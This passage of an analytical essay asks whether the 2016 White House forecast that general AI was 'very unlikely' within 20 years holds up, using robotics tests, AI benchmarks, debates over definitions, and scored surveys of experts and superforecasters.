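| One system succeeds at broader, less structured tasks | A robot that cleans a house as well as a person | Visible in computer work, but no such robot exists |
| One method replaces several | A single method for applications that used to need different ones | Met by about 2022 |
| Researchers solve a specific problem, usually transfer learning | A translation model that quickly learns new language pairs or Russian poetry | Met for language, partly met for robots |

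### A robot that cleans the house

The Council's robot had to be "as capable as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning tasks." No robot on sale or in a laboratory comes near this. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, rated the best robots on six household jobs in February for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They rated a job "validated in lab" if robots had shown most of the necessary skills in controlled settings with reasonable reliability, and "significant limits" if robots were not close to doing it in a real home.

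| Job | Rating | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Commercial use on the full range of clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Success on the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | One robot that does the dishes, the storing and the surfaces |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits | Lifting the bag out of an indoor bin and closing it |
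| Water plants | Significant limits | Pouring without spills or wet leaves |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Pasta, salad, and learning new recipes from a few examples |

The main difficulty is variety. Robots from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months, and 99 percent of the towels passed the quality check. But towels are much alike, and a household robot has to handle beds, kitchens and piles of toys it has never encountered.

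Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tested this in September. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots running its new Helix 2.5 model to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. It had trained the robots on these chores elsewhere but collected no data in the 30 homes. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the living-room test, that a partly finished chore earned nothing, and that a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), on another Chinese site, 凤凰网.

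The 56 percent success rate was a large improvement over the 9 percent achieved by a model with the same task training but without Figure's new pretraining on recordings of human behavior. It is still far short of a person. If a visit consisted of all three chores, and each independently succeeded 56 percent of the time, the robot would finish all three on about 18 percent of visits. The test also left out dishes, floors and bathrooms. Figure cautions that it has not solved general humanoid robotics, as Salvador (2026) notes in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

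People can already pay for something like the Council's robot. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics rents out humanoids at $30 an hour to vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the trash, in a pilot open to 1,000 households. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* gives the answer "Not quite" in its headline. Another company, 1X, is taking orders for its $20,000 NEO robot, but NEO doesn't meet the milestone because it needs a person on call. Owners can book a human expert to supervise harder jobs remotely. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, found NEO's hands impressive but thought it still needed reliable autonomy for everyday chores.

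The robot was only an example of the sign, which was a single system handling a widening range of less structured tasks. This has clearly happened in work done at a computer, where one general-purpose model can now write software, summarize a contract and plan a trip. The researchers of 2016 happened to pick their example from the kind of work that has proved hardest to automate, so an official who watched only for the robot would not yet have seen a warning.

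### One method for many kinds of data

In 2016, engineers generally used one type of neural network for images and another for translation and speech. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer, which they designed mainly for translation.

A transformer cuts a text into short pieces, called tokens, and turns each one into a list of numbers. It then updates each list by mixing in information from the other tokens, with more weight on the relevant ones. In "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big," for example, the list for "it" should draw heavily on "trophy." The calculation is

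attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers that the model computes from the tokens, with one row per token. Multiplying Q by K produces a score for how well each token matches every other. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a row in K, keeps the scores from becoming too large, and softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1. The model then uses these weights to average the rows of V. It repeats this through many layers, and training adjusts the model until its output is good.

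The tokens in the formula don't have to be words, so other researchers mainly needed a way to divide other kinds of data into tokens. In 2020 a Google team divided pictures into small squares and treated each square like a word. Computer code is already text, and in 2021 OpenAI described Codex, a language model it had trained further on public code. A year later OpenAI released Whisper, which turns a recording into a chart of its frequencies over time and transcribes speech from the chart. Developers have since built single models that accept text, images and sound together.

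Robotics is also moving toward general models. Rivière and Denain found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a general pretrained model. The Toyota Research Institute compared a general model with single-task models in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, and the general model did as well or better on nearly all the tasks. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a single network that controls both a robot's hands and where it walks.

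The Council wanted "a single method" for a range of applications that had previously needed several, and the transformer clearly meets that description. It is less clear that AI has "unified" its different styles, to use the Council's word. The Council's report borrowed computer scientist Pedro Domingos's list of five "tribes" of AI researchers, including one that uses logic and one that builds networks inspired by the brain. The network builders have since taken over most of the tribes' problems, with less merging of approaches than "unified" suggests. Simple commercial robots are a partial exception, since purpose-built systems already work well in warehouses and deliveries.

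This milestone is also weaker evidence about general AI than the other two, because a method can work on every kind of data even if no system that uses it is as good as a person at every task.

### Transfer learning

The Council imagined that a model trained to translate English into Spanish could learn Chinese-to-French translation, or how to write poetry in Russian, much faster than a model starting from scratch. Part of this came true within about a month. In November 2016 Melvin Johnson and colleagues at Google published *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, which describes training one network on several language pairs at once. A marker at the start of each sentence told the network which language to translate into. One version learned to translate between English and Portuguese and between English and Spanish. It could then translate Portuguese directly into Spanish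 without having seen any examples of that pair.

At first, the network scored about 25 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one, while translating through English in two steps scored about 31. After a little extra training on Portuguese and Spanish, the network scored nearly 32, slightly better than a network trained only on that pair. That is close to what the Council meant by learning a new task more quickly. Google's test was easier than the Council's example in one respect, because the network had already been trained on both languages and only the combination was new.

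By 2020, GPT-3 could translate after seeing a few examples, and today's chatbots write Russian poems on request. These poems are weaker evidence of transfer than Google's experiment, in which the researchers knew exactly what they had left out of the training data. Developers train chatbots on text that includes plenty of Russian poetry, so it is hard to tell how much a model carried over from other tasks and how much it learned from Russian poems.

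Robotics companies have run similar experiments. Physical Intelligence trained versions of its π0.5 household robot model without certain sources of data and tested them on unfamiliar objects. The full version succeeded 94 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent without web data and 31 percent without one of the sets of data from other robots. Web data seems to have helped a robot handle real objects, which is transfer across a much wider gap than the one between two languages. Figure's improvement from 9 to 56 percent also came from transfer, from people to robots. But Rivière and Denain regard transfer to new objects and places as the main bottleneck in robotics, and warn that most demonstrations don't test it.

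The researchers the Council consulted had described rival routes to general AI. Some thought it would come through transfer learning rather than through broadening narrow systems or merging existing methods. In practice the three have been hard to separate, because a single method trained on very varied data transfers what it learns, which lets one system take on broader tasks. The milestones were a better guide to the following decade than the Council's estimate of "at least decades," though both came from the same consultations.

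### What AI can do at a computer

The Council defines general AI by performance, so a machine can qualify without working like a brain or being conscious. There are now several ways to measure AI performance.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

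Succeeding half the time is a low standard, however. An employee who failed half of their three-day assignments would probably soon lose the job. The measurements are also imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test had few very long tasks and the model was near the limit of what it could measure. METR has since added harder tasks but still says capabilities are getting harder to measure.

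A more basic problem is that the tasks are mostly software work. *Against the METR graph*, from the news site Transformer, disputes that the graph shows AI will soon replace much of the world's knowledge work. Programming suits AI unusually well because a computer can check whether the code runs, which gives developers a clear signal to train on. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the recent speedup may not extend to work that is harder to check. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so AI may be improving at such work too, but more slowly.

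*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work. It tested AI agents on real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation, and measured how often their work was at least as good as the paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. Thirteen months later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 percent.

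Fable 5.2 therefore still fails almost 59 percent of the projects. Whether this counts against general AI depends on whom the Council's definition means by "a person". A professional would consider that failure rate very poor. But Mazeika and colleagues compared AI with the people best suited to each job, and nobody is a professional in every field. Most adults cannot design a building or animate a video, and an average adult would probably fail far more than 59 percent of the same projects.

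The most impressive single result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on November 20, 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Claude found the proof. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Alpöge said he guided the approach until Claude far outpaced him near the end, so the work was partly a collaboration.

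Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so on this task AI has done more than match people. But the definition concerns the range of tasks an AI can do, and the Council warned in a footnote that it is "tempting but incorrect" to infer broad ability from success at one task. That warning applies less to Claude, which people also use for a wide range of ordinary work, than to chess programs, which could only play chess. Even so, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is no evidence that a model can keep track of a client's changing wishes over several months.

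### The case that general AI exists

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) argues that current AI has general intelligence. Its four authors, two of them philosophers, start from how people judge one another. People accept that a stranger is intelligent because of what the stranger can do, without looking inside the stranger's brain or giving every possible test, and they become more confident as the tasks get harder.

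Chen and colleagues apply this standard to machines in three tiers, which Johnson summarized for UC San Diego. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what Alan Turing proposed as a test in 1950. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They argue that leading language models already meet the first two tiers, and they don't require the third for general intelligence because very few people could pass it. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist.

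The argument is strongest where critics ask more of machines than of people. A paralyzed physicist cannot clean a kitchen, but nobody doubts the physicist's general intelligence, so the failures of household robots don't show that AI lacks it. A person also doesn't have to be good at everything to be generally intelligent. The argument has become stronger since February, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is at least a candidate for the top tier.

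*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical reply, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence," and so answer a slightly different question from the one in dispute. The difference matters for the White House forecast because someone can have general intelligence and still be very bad at many things, while the Council required a machine to be at least as good as a person across the full range of tasks.

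### The case that it does not

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried to check the range directly in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define general AI as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of human intelligence testing, and adapted the tests for machines. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means general AI.

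| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for memory matter most to the case. The tests measure, for example, whether a system can keep applying a correction without a reminder, or recall the gist of a film it saw earlier. People depend on this kind of memory all the time. A brilliant new employee who forgot every conversation overnight would be of limited use.

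Even a spectacular success can have little effect on the verdict from these tests. They cover the mathematics that a well-educated adult might know, and GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not have raised its score. Household robots don't affect the score either, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately excluded physical skills.

Eric Schmidt, whose nonprofit had expected "the next level of AGI" during 2025, is one of the paper's more than 30 authors. The best model tested was little more than halfway to general AI under the paper's October 2025 definition.

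The main weakness of the approach is that it may demand more than people can do. A deaf person would lose points for auditory processing, and someone with severe amnesia would score close to zero on storing memories, but both can be generally intelligent. A 100-point requirement demands every ability at once, and many well-educated adults might not meet it. The equal weights are also a choice, and different weights would change the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of general AI, adds that the definition does not specify whether a system must act on its own or can pass by performing well only when prompted.

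The scores are old for this field. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about two and a half years after GPT-4, and scored 30 points higher, a gain of roughly 12 points a year. At that rate a model released now would score in the low 70s, and progress has sped up since. But both models scored zero on storing new memories, so the trend gives no reason to expect a newer model to earn the 10 points for that ability.

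Hendrycks and colleagues have the better argument under the Council's definition. It covers "the full range of cognitive tasks", so a system should be checked across that range, while Chen and colleagues look for enough hard tasks to make general intelligence the best explanation. A system that could not form lasting memories would do worse than most people at ordinary cognitive tasks such as learning a job or getting to know a colleague. Developers may have partly fixed this since 2025, and an average adult is a much easier standard than a professional. But the best model fails most freelance projects, and time horizons are measured at a 50% success rate, so the evidence does not show that general AI in the Council's main sense had arrived by December 2026.

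### How the wording decides the forecast

The cover letter uses a looser definition. In it, Holdren and Smith called it very unlikely that machines would have "broadly-applicable intelligence comparable to or exceeding that of humans." "Broadly-applicable" is weaker than "the full range," and "comparable to" is weaker than "at least as advanced." The main text uses the stricter wording and says flatly "at least decades." The cover letter therefore gave a more careful probability, but for a milestone that was easier to reach.

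| What has to exist | By December 2026? | The cover letter's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence by the standards people apply to one another (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | Already wrong |
| Broadly applicable intelligence comparable to a human's (cover letter) | Arguably yes | Wrong, or close to it |
| A well-educated adult's level in ten mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No, on the 2025 scores | Open |
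| An average adult's level in every cognitive task (the Council's definition, lenient reading) | Probably not | Open |
| A professional's level in every cognitive task (the Council's definition, strict reading) | No | Open |
| A person's level in physical work too | No | Open |

If Chen and colleagues are right, the forecast failed less than halfway through its period and has a Brier score of at least 0.64. Nobody can score any of the last four rows yet.

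The fairest test is the wording Holdren and Smith chose. An AI that proves theorems, writes software and matches paid professionals on two freelance projects in five has broadly applicable intelligence in the ordinary sense of the phrase. "Comparable" is more debatable, since current systems are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. A reader in 2016 shown a description of today's models would probably have said that the "very unlikely" event had happened, or very nearly, but could reasonably have said that it had not if they held the Council to its formal definition.

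The stricter tests also have until October 2036 to be met, and the rate of progress may be rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

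If that continues, the forecast is also at risk of being wrong under the stricter definitions, at least those that leave out physical work. But outsiders can't check the finding properly, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR also reported that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

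## Whether officials did worse than experts

The White House's forecast may have been as good as anyone else's in 2016, even if it turns out to be wrong. AI researchers and professional forecasters have answered similar questions several times since 2012, usually with numbers, so the officials' forecast can be judged against theirs without waiting until 2036.

### The survey the White House cited

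When the National Science and Technology Council suggested surveying experts about general AI, it gave as an example a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence," meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 (31 percent) replied. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

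The survey had no question about 2036, but a straight line between its first two answers, 10 percent by 2022 and 50 percent by 2040, gives a probability of roughly 41 percent. That is about twice the top of the 5 to 20 percent range that US intelligence agencies assign to "very unlikely."

The higher number is not automatically the better forecast. On the Brier score, the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, the forecast with the better expected score is the one closer to the true chance. The dividing line is halfway between the two forecasts:

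(12.5% + 41%) / 2 ≈ 27%

The officials' midpoint of 12.5 percent was a better forecast than the survey's if the true chance in 2016 of general AI arriving by 2036 was below about 27 percent, and a worse one if it was higher. If general AI does not arrive by then, the officials' penalty for error will be 0.02 and the survey's 0.17. If it does, the penalties will be 0.77 for the officials and 0.35 for the survey.

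The 41 percent also depends heavily on who replied. Müller and Bostrom polled four groups, and the straight-line method gives a different result for each:

| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Estimate for 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 31% |
| Conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 41% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 31% |
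| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 28% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 41% |

People at the general AI conferences sent 42 percent of the replies, and their medians for 10 and 50 percent match the overall ones. They had chosen to work on general AI, so they were probably more hopeful about it than most researchers. The most-cited authors are closer to the experts a government would normally consult. Their 28 percent is only slightly above "very unlikely," and the dividing line falls to about 20 percent when officials are compared with them.

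The definitions also differ. The survey's machine does most jobs as well as a typical person, while the Council's matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. The Council's version is harder to build in that respect, so the same respondents would presumably have given it a lower chance. But many jobs involve physical work, which the Council left out, and that makes the survey's version harder. Müller and Bostrom also told people to assume that science would continue without a major disruption, and they excluded the 4 percent who said the chance would never reach 50 percent. Both choices make the survey's dates somewhat earlier.

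It is harder to say how the people who did not reply would have changed the result. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 non-respondents to answer, and three did. The two from the most-cited group expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their colleagues did. This doesn't support the suspicion that skeptics had stayed away, but three people are too few to rule it out.

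The Council knew about the 2040 median and called the survey's predictions "highly uncertain." Discounting them was reasonable, but the Council did not explain why it preferred a much lower number, and its cover letter does not mention the survey.

### Researchers asked in the same months

A better comparison is a survey that ran from May 3 to June 28, 2016, while the White House was holding its workshops. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted all 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Their definition of high-level machine intelligence was much stricter, requiring that unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

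Some respondents estimated the chance that this would happen within 20 years, almost exactly the period the White House chose. Their median answer was 10 percent, according to the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) by AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey. That is well inside the range for "very unlikely," so the officials and the typical machine learning researcher agreed. The Council could not have copied the answer, because Grace and colleagues published their paper the following year.

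However, the researchers' answers varied greatly with the wording of the question. The table shows five versions of the result, each given as the chance within 20 years. The second and third figures are straight-line estimates.

| What machines would have to do | How the figure is obtained | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Beat workers at every task | Median answer for 20 years | 10% |
| Beat workers at every task | Median years for a 10% and a 50% chance | about 18% |
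| Beat workers at every task | Average of everyone's forecasts | about 22% |
| Beat workers in every occupation | Median answer for 20 years | 0.01% |
| Beat workers in every occupation | Average of everyone's forecasts | 10% |

The averages are higher than the medians because a minority of researchers expected such machines soon. The gap between tasks and occupations is much harder to explain. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, yet the median researcher thought the first a thousand times more likely than the second. Answers to the same question also depended on how it was asked. Researchers asked when the chance would reach 50 percent typically said in 40 years, while those asked for the chance in 40 years typically said 30 percent.

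Most of these researchers had probably never worked out a forecast, and gave whatever number seemed sensible when they got the email. This weakens any claim that the White House ignored what experts knew. It equally weakens the Council's appeal to an expert consensus, because the experts contradicted themselves as well as each other.

Forecasts also differed widely by region. The combined forecast of researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia reached even odds in 30 years, while that of researchers who had been undergraduates in North America took 74. The White House held all its workshops in the United States, so it may have heard mostly from the more skeptical group.

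Researchers who gave a 10 percent chance to machines that beat workers at everything would probably have given a higher chance to machines that meet the looser definition of matching people at mental work. The cover letter was therefore in line with expert opinion or slightly more skeptical. The main text, which ruled out general AI for "at least decades," was more certain than most versions of the survey could support.

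### How the experts' dates moved

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the results for machines that beat workers at every task. The last column again uses a straight line, so it is approximate.

| Survey | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Estimate for 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 22% |
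| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 19% |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 28% |

The date for even odds of human-level AI moved by one year over the first six years, then became 13 years earlier in the single year in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. A separate survey in 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), had found no sign of this shift. New respondents put even odds at 2060, while a group that had also answered in 2016 moved its date from 2062 to 2076.

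In January 2021, the National Security Commission on AI wrote that general AI was "decades away". The commission was no slower to react to GPT-3 than researchers were, since the dates they gave in 2022 hardly differed from those of 2016. But it expressed less doubt than they did. A straight line through the researchers' 2022 answers gives about a 25 percent chance of general AI by 2041, a date the commission's wording ruled out.

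The 2023 survey is much bigger than the others, with 2,778 replies, but AI Impacts reports that only 15 percent of the people it reached responded. Low response rates are normal for such surveys, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites another large poll of AI researchers with a rate of 4 percent. In 2016 Grace and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents by seniority, citations, gender and country, and found only small differences. They also kept the subject out of the invitation so that people with strong views would not be especially likely to open it. These precautions help, but the two groups may still have differed in their views on general AI, even with similar backgrounds.

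### Scoring the researchers

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a high school essay, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore 2023) found that the researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by February 2023, and ten were. Their Brier score, a measure of forecast error on which lower is better, was 0.19. It would have been about 0.26 if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, or two-thirds as long.

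That looks good, but predicting how many tasks would be done was easier than predicting which ones. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 would be done could have given each a 31 percent chance and scored about 0.21. The researchers did only slightly better. They expected too much from robots and game-playing programs, and too little from programs that write text and code. Levermore's method also lowers their measured accuracy somewhat, because he rounded most forecasts down to the nearest probability in the survey instead of estimating the values in between.

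Scott Alexander, a writer and psychiatrist, graded the same list in *Through a Glass Darkly* and got similar results. The 2016 researchers had predicted six tasks too early and six too late. The 2022 researchers did far worse by his grading, despite having six more years of evidence. Nine tasks were done earlier than they expected and none later. For eight of those nine, they had put the chance of such an early date below 10 percent.

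AI had already done some of those tasks when the survey went out. A program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the typical answer in 2022 for when this would happen was 2027. Respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something already achieved, and taken the question to mean something harder. That cannot explain their answers about the five tasks that ChatGPT achieved three months later, which typically ranged from four to ten years.

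Alexander suggests that many people always predict an event the same number of years away, choosing a number that sounds reasonable. Someone who always says "about six years" will be right if asked six years before the event, but not if asked three months before. The data partly support him. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date moved three years later, half the shift expected if people had kept predicting the same number of years ahead. If he is right, the good score from 2016 was partly luck.

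The largest error was in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the forecast for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than forecast, though formally validating the result could take several years. In November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of another such problem, the Riemann hypothesis.

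This evidence shows that experts in building AI were only modestly skilled at predicting it, so officials would have gained little by copying their numbers exactly. It doesn't show that the researchers' dates for general AI are wrong by a similar amount, because the survey tasks are much smaller than general AI.

### Professional forecasters

If AI researchers are not especially good at forecasting, people who forecast as a job or a hobby might do better. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this in 2022 with 80 "superforecasters," who had done very well in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. They worked in teams for four months, and the organizers offered rewards for accuracy and persuasive arguments.

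One question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that general AI exists. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the median answers for 2030 and 2050, from which a straight line gives an estimate for 2036:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | Estimate for 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 7% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 16% |
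| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 20% |

All three estimates fall within the range for "very unlikely," six years after the White House used the phrase. But only five AI experts answered this question, and Bostrom's opinion is an odd test of whether general AI exists. The forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

The superforecasters were not very consistent either. In a follow-up survey, they gave general AI a 13 percent chance by 2070, less than they had given Bostrom's announcement by 2050. The new question used a tougher definition, which required cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or AI that transformed the world just as much. But the definition cannot explain why about 26 percent of them gave general AI at least a 50 percent chance by 2070, while about 38 percent agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072.

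Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a newer panel's answers from April and May 2026, when AI was already far more capable than the White House had imagined. To meet its definition of general AI, a commercial system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

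The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Multiplying the two gives

0.80 × 0.25 = 20%

by 2039, and therefore somewhat less by October 2036. The median date for the superforecasters was slightly earlier, 2047. Half way through the White House's 20 years, a large panel of experts was still giving an answer that its authors could have described as "very unlikely."

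The calculation is rough because it multiplies medians that may come from different people. The standard is also higher than the Council's, which compares a machine with "a person" rather than with the top tenth of professionals. The question was about what panelists would say, which is not quite the same as what will be true. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had already corrected an earlier report after critics objected that it presented a forecast of the panel's future opinions as a plain probability.

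The panel's record on short-term questions is a more serious reason for doubt. In one round, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14 percent on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. In the spring of 2026, the experts expected METR's time horizon, measured at an 80 percent success rate, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before that survey closed.

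Todd compared many such forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd had a stake in the result because he had argued in 2025 that general AI might well arrive by 2030, but he also judged his own forecasts too slow. He notes that most forecasters, including him, were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output yet.

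The evidence is mixed on whether people who expect general AI soon are better forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on a set of questions about 2025 as people who expected it later. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference could be chance. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in the same exercise was about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive, because they disagree about what those scores will lead to.

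Expert opinion at the end of 2026 is at least as divided as it was in 2016. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts were saying superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. An official seeking the expert view today could find respectable support for almost any date from 2027 to the second half of the century.

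### People who gave earlier dates

Some people had been predicting much earlier dates for general AI well before 2016. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had for years predicted that it would arrive around 2028. *Walsh 2017 Survey*, an archived index of expert polls, describes a poll at a 2011 conference on general AI in which nearly half of the 60 participants expected it before 2030. If general AI arrives in the next few years, these forecasts will prove much more accurate than the White House's.

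But other experts were just as confident in the opposite direction. In 2006 many of the field's leading figures met at Dartmouth College to mark 50 years of AI research, and the organizers asked when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, nine said within 25 years, 14 said in 26 to 50 years, 50 said in more than 50 years, and 50 said never, according to Müller and Bostrom. Compared with those answers, the White House was slightly optimistic.

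A single success among many guesses is also weak evidence of skill. Suppose 100 people each pick a year at random between 2020 and 2100, and general AI arrives in 2030. The chance that at least one of them is within a year of the right date is about 98 percent. The press would probably interview that person and ignore the other 99.

Legg's date was more than a random guess, and building an AI company on a belief shows more commitment than answering a survey. But to give his date more weight in 2016, officials would have needed a reason to trust him over equally distinguished people who said never. A record of successful forecasts about AI would have been a good reason, but very few people had one. The officials could still have included the early dates in their range, which the Council did only in a footnote.

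### What audits of old forecasts show

A footnote in the National Science and Technology Council's report cites two reviews of past forecasts. One, the 50-year review by Carrie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consulting firm, found that technology forecasts beyond ten years were rarely better than coin flips. For the other, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh collected 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when AI would arrive. According to the Council, most of them expected general AI within the next 20 years.

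Mullins's finding should have made the officials less confident. If a forecaster always says 12.5 percent and the events happen half the time, the average Brier score is 0.39, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. But the finding doesn't apply as directly to general AI. Long-range forecasts usually say that something will happen by a certain date, and they can fail in many ways. The White House predicted that something very difficult would *not* happen, and predictions of that kind are usually more likely to be right. The unreliability of long-range forecasts is not a good reason to give cold fusion or a cure for aging a 50 percent chance.

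The 95 predictions seem to support the White House more strongly. Everyone who predicted before 1996 that general AI would arrive within 20 years had been proved wrong by 2016. But the collection is weaker evidence because it contains only predictions that people chose to make, and someone who thinks AI is 20 years away has more reason to write about it than someone who thinks it is a century away.

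Polls of experts give a different picture from the best-known predictions. Müller and Bostrom describe one that the British researcher Donald Michie published in 1973, of 67 British and American computer scientists. The most popular answer for when machines would reach adult human intelligence was more than 50 years. Participants at the 2006 Dartmouth meeting were even more skeptical. Some researchers did spend half a century promising general AI in 20 years, and theirs were the promises people remembered, but the field as a whole did not. The officials were right to distrust those promises, but should not have treated them as typical of expert opinion, and still less as proof that experts always predict general AI too early.

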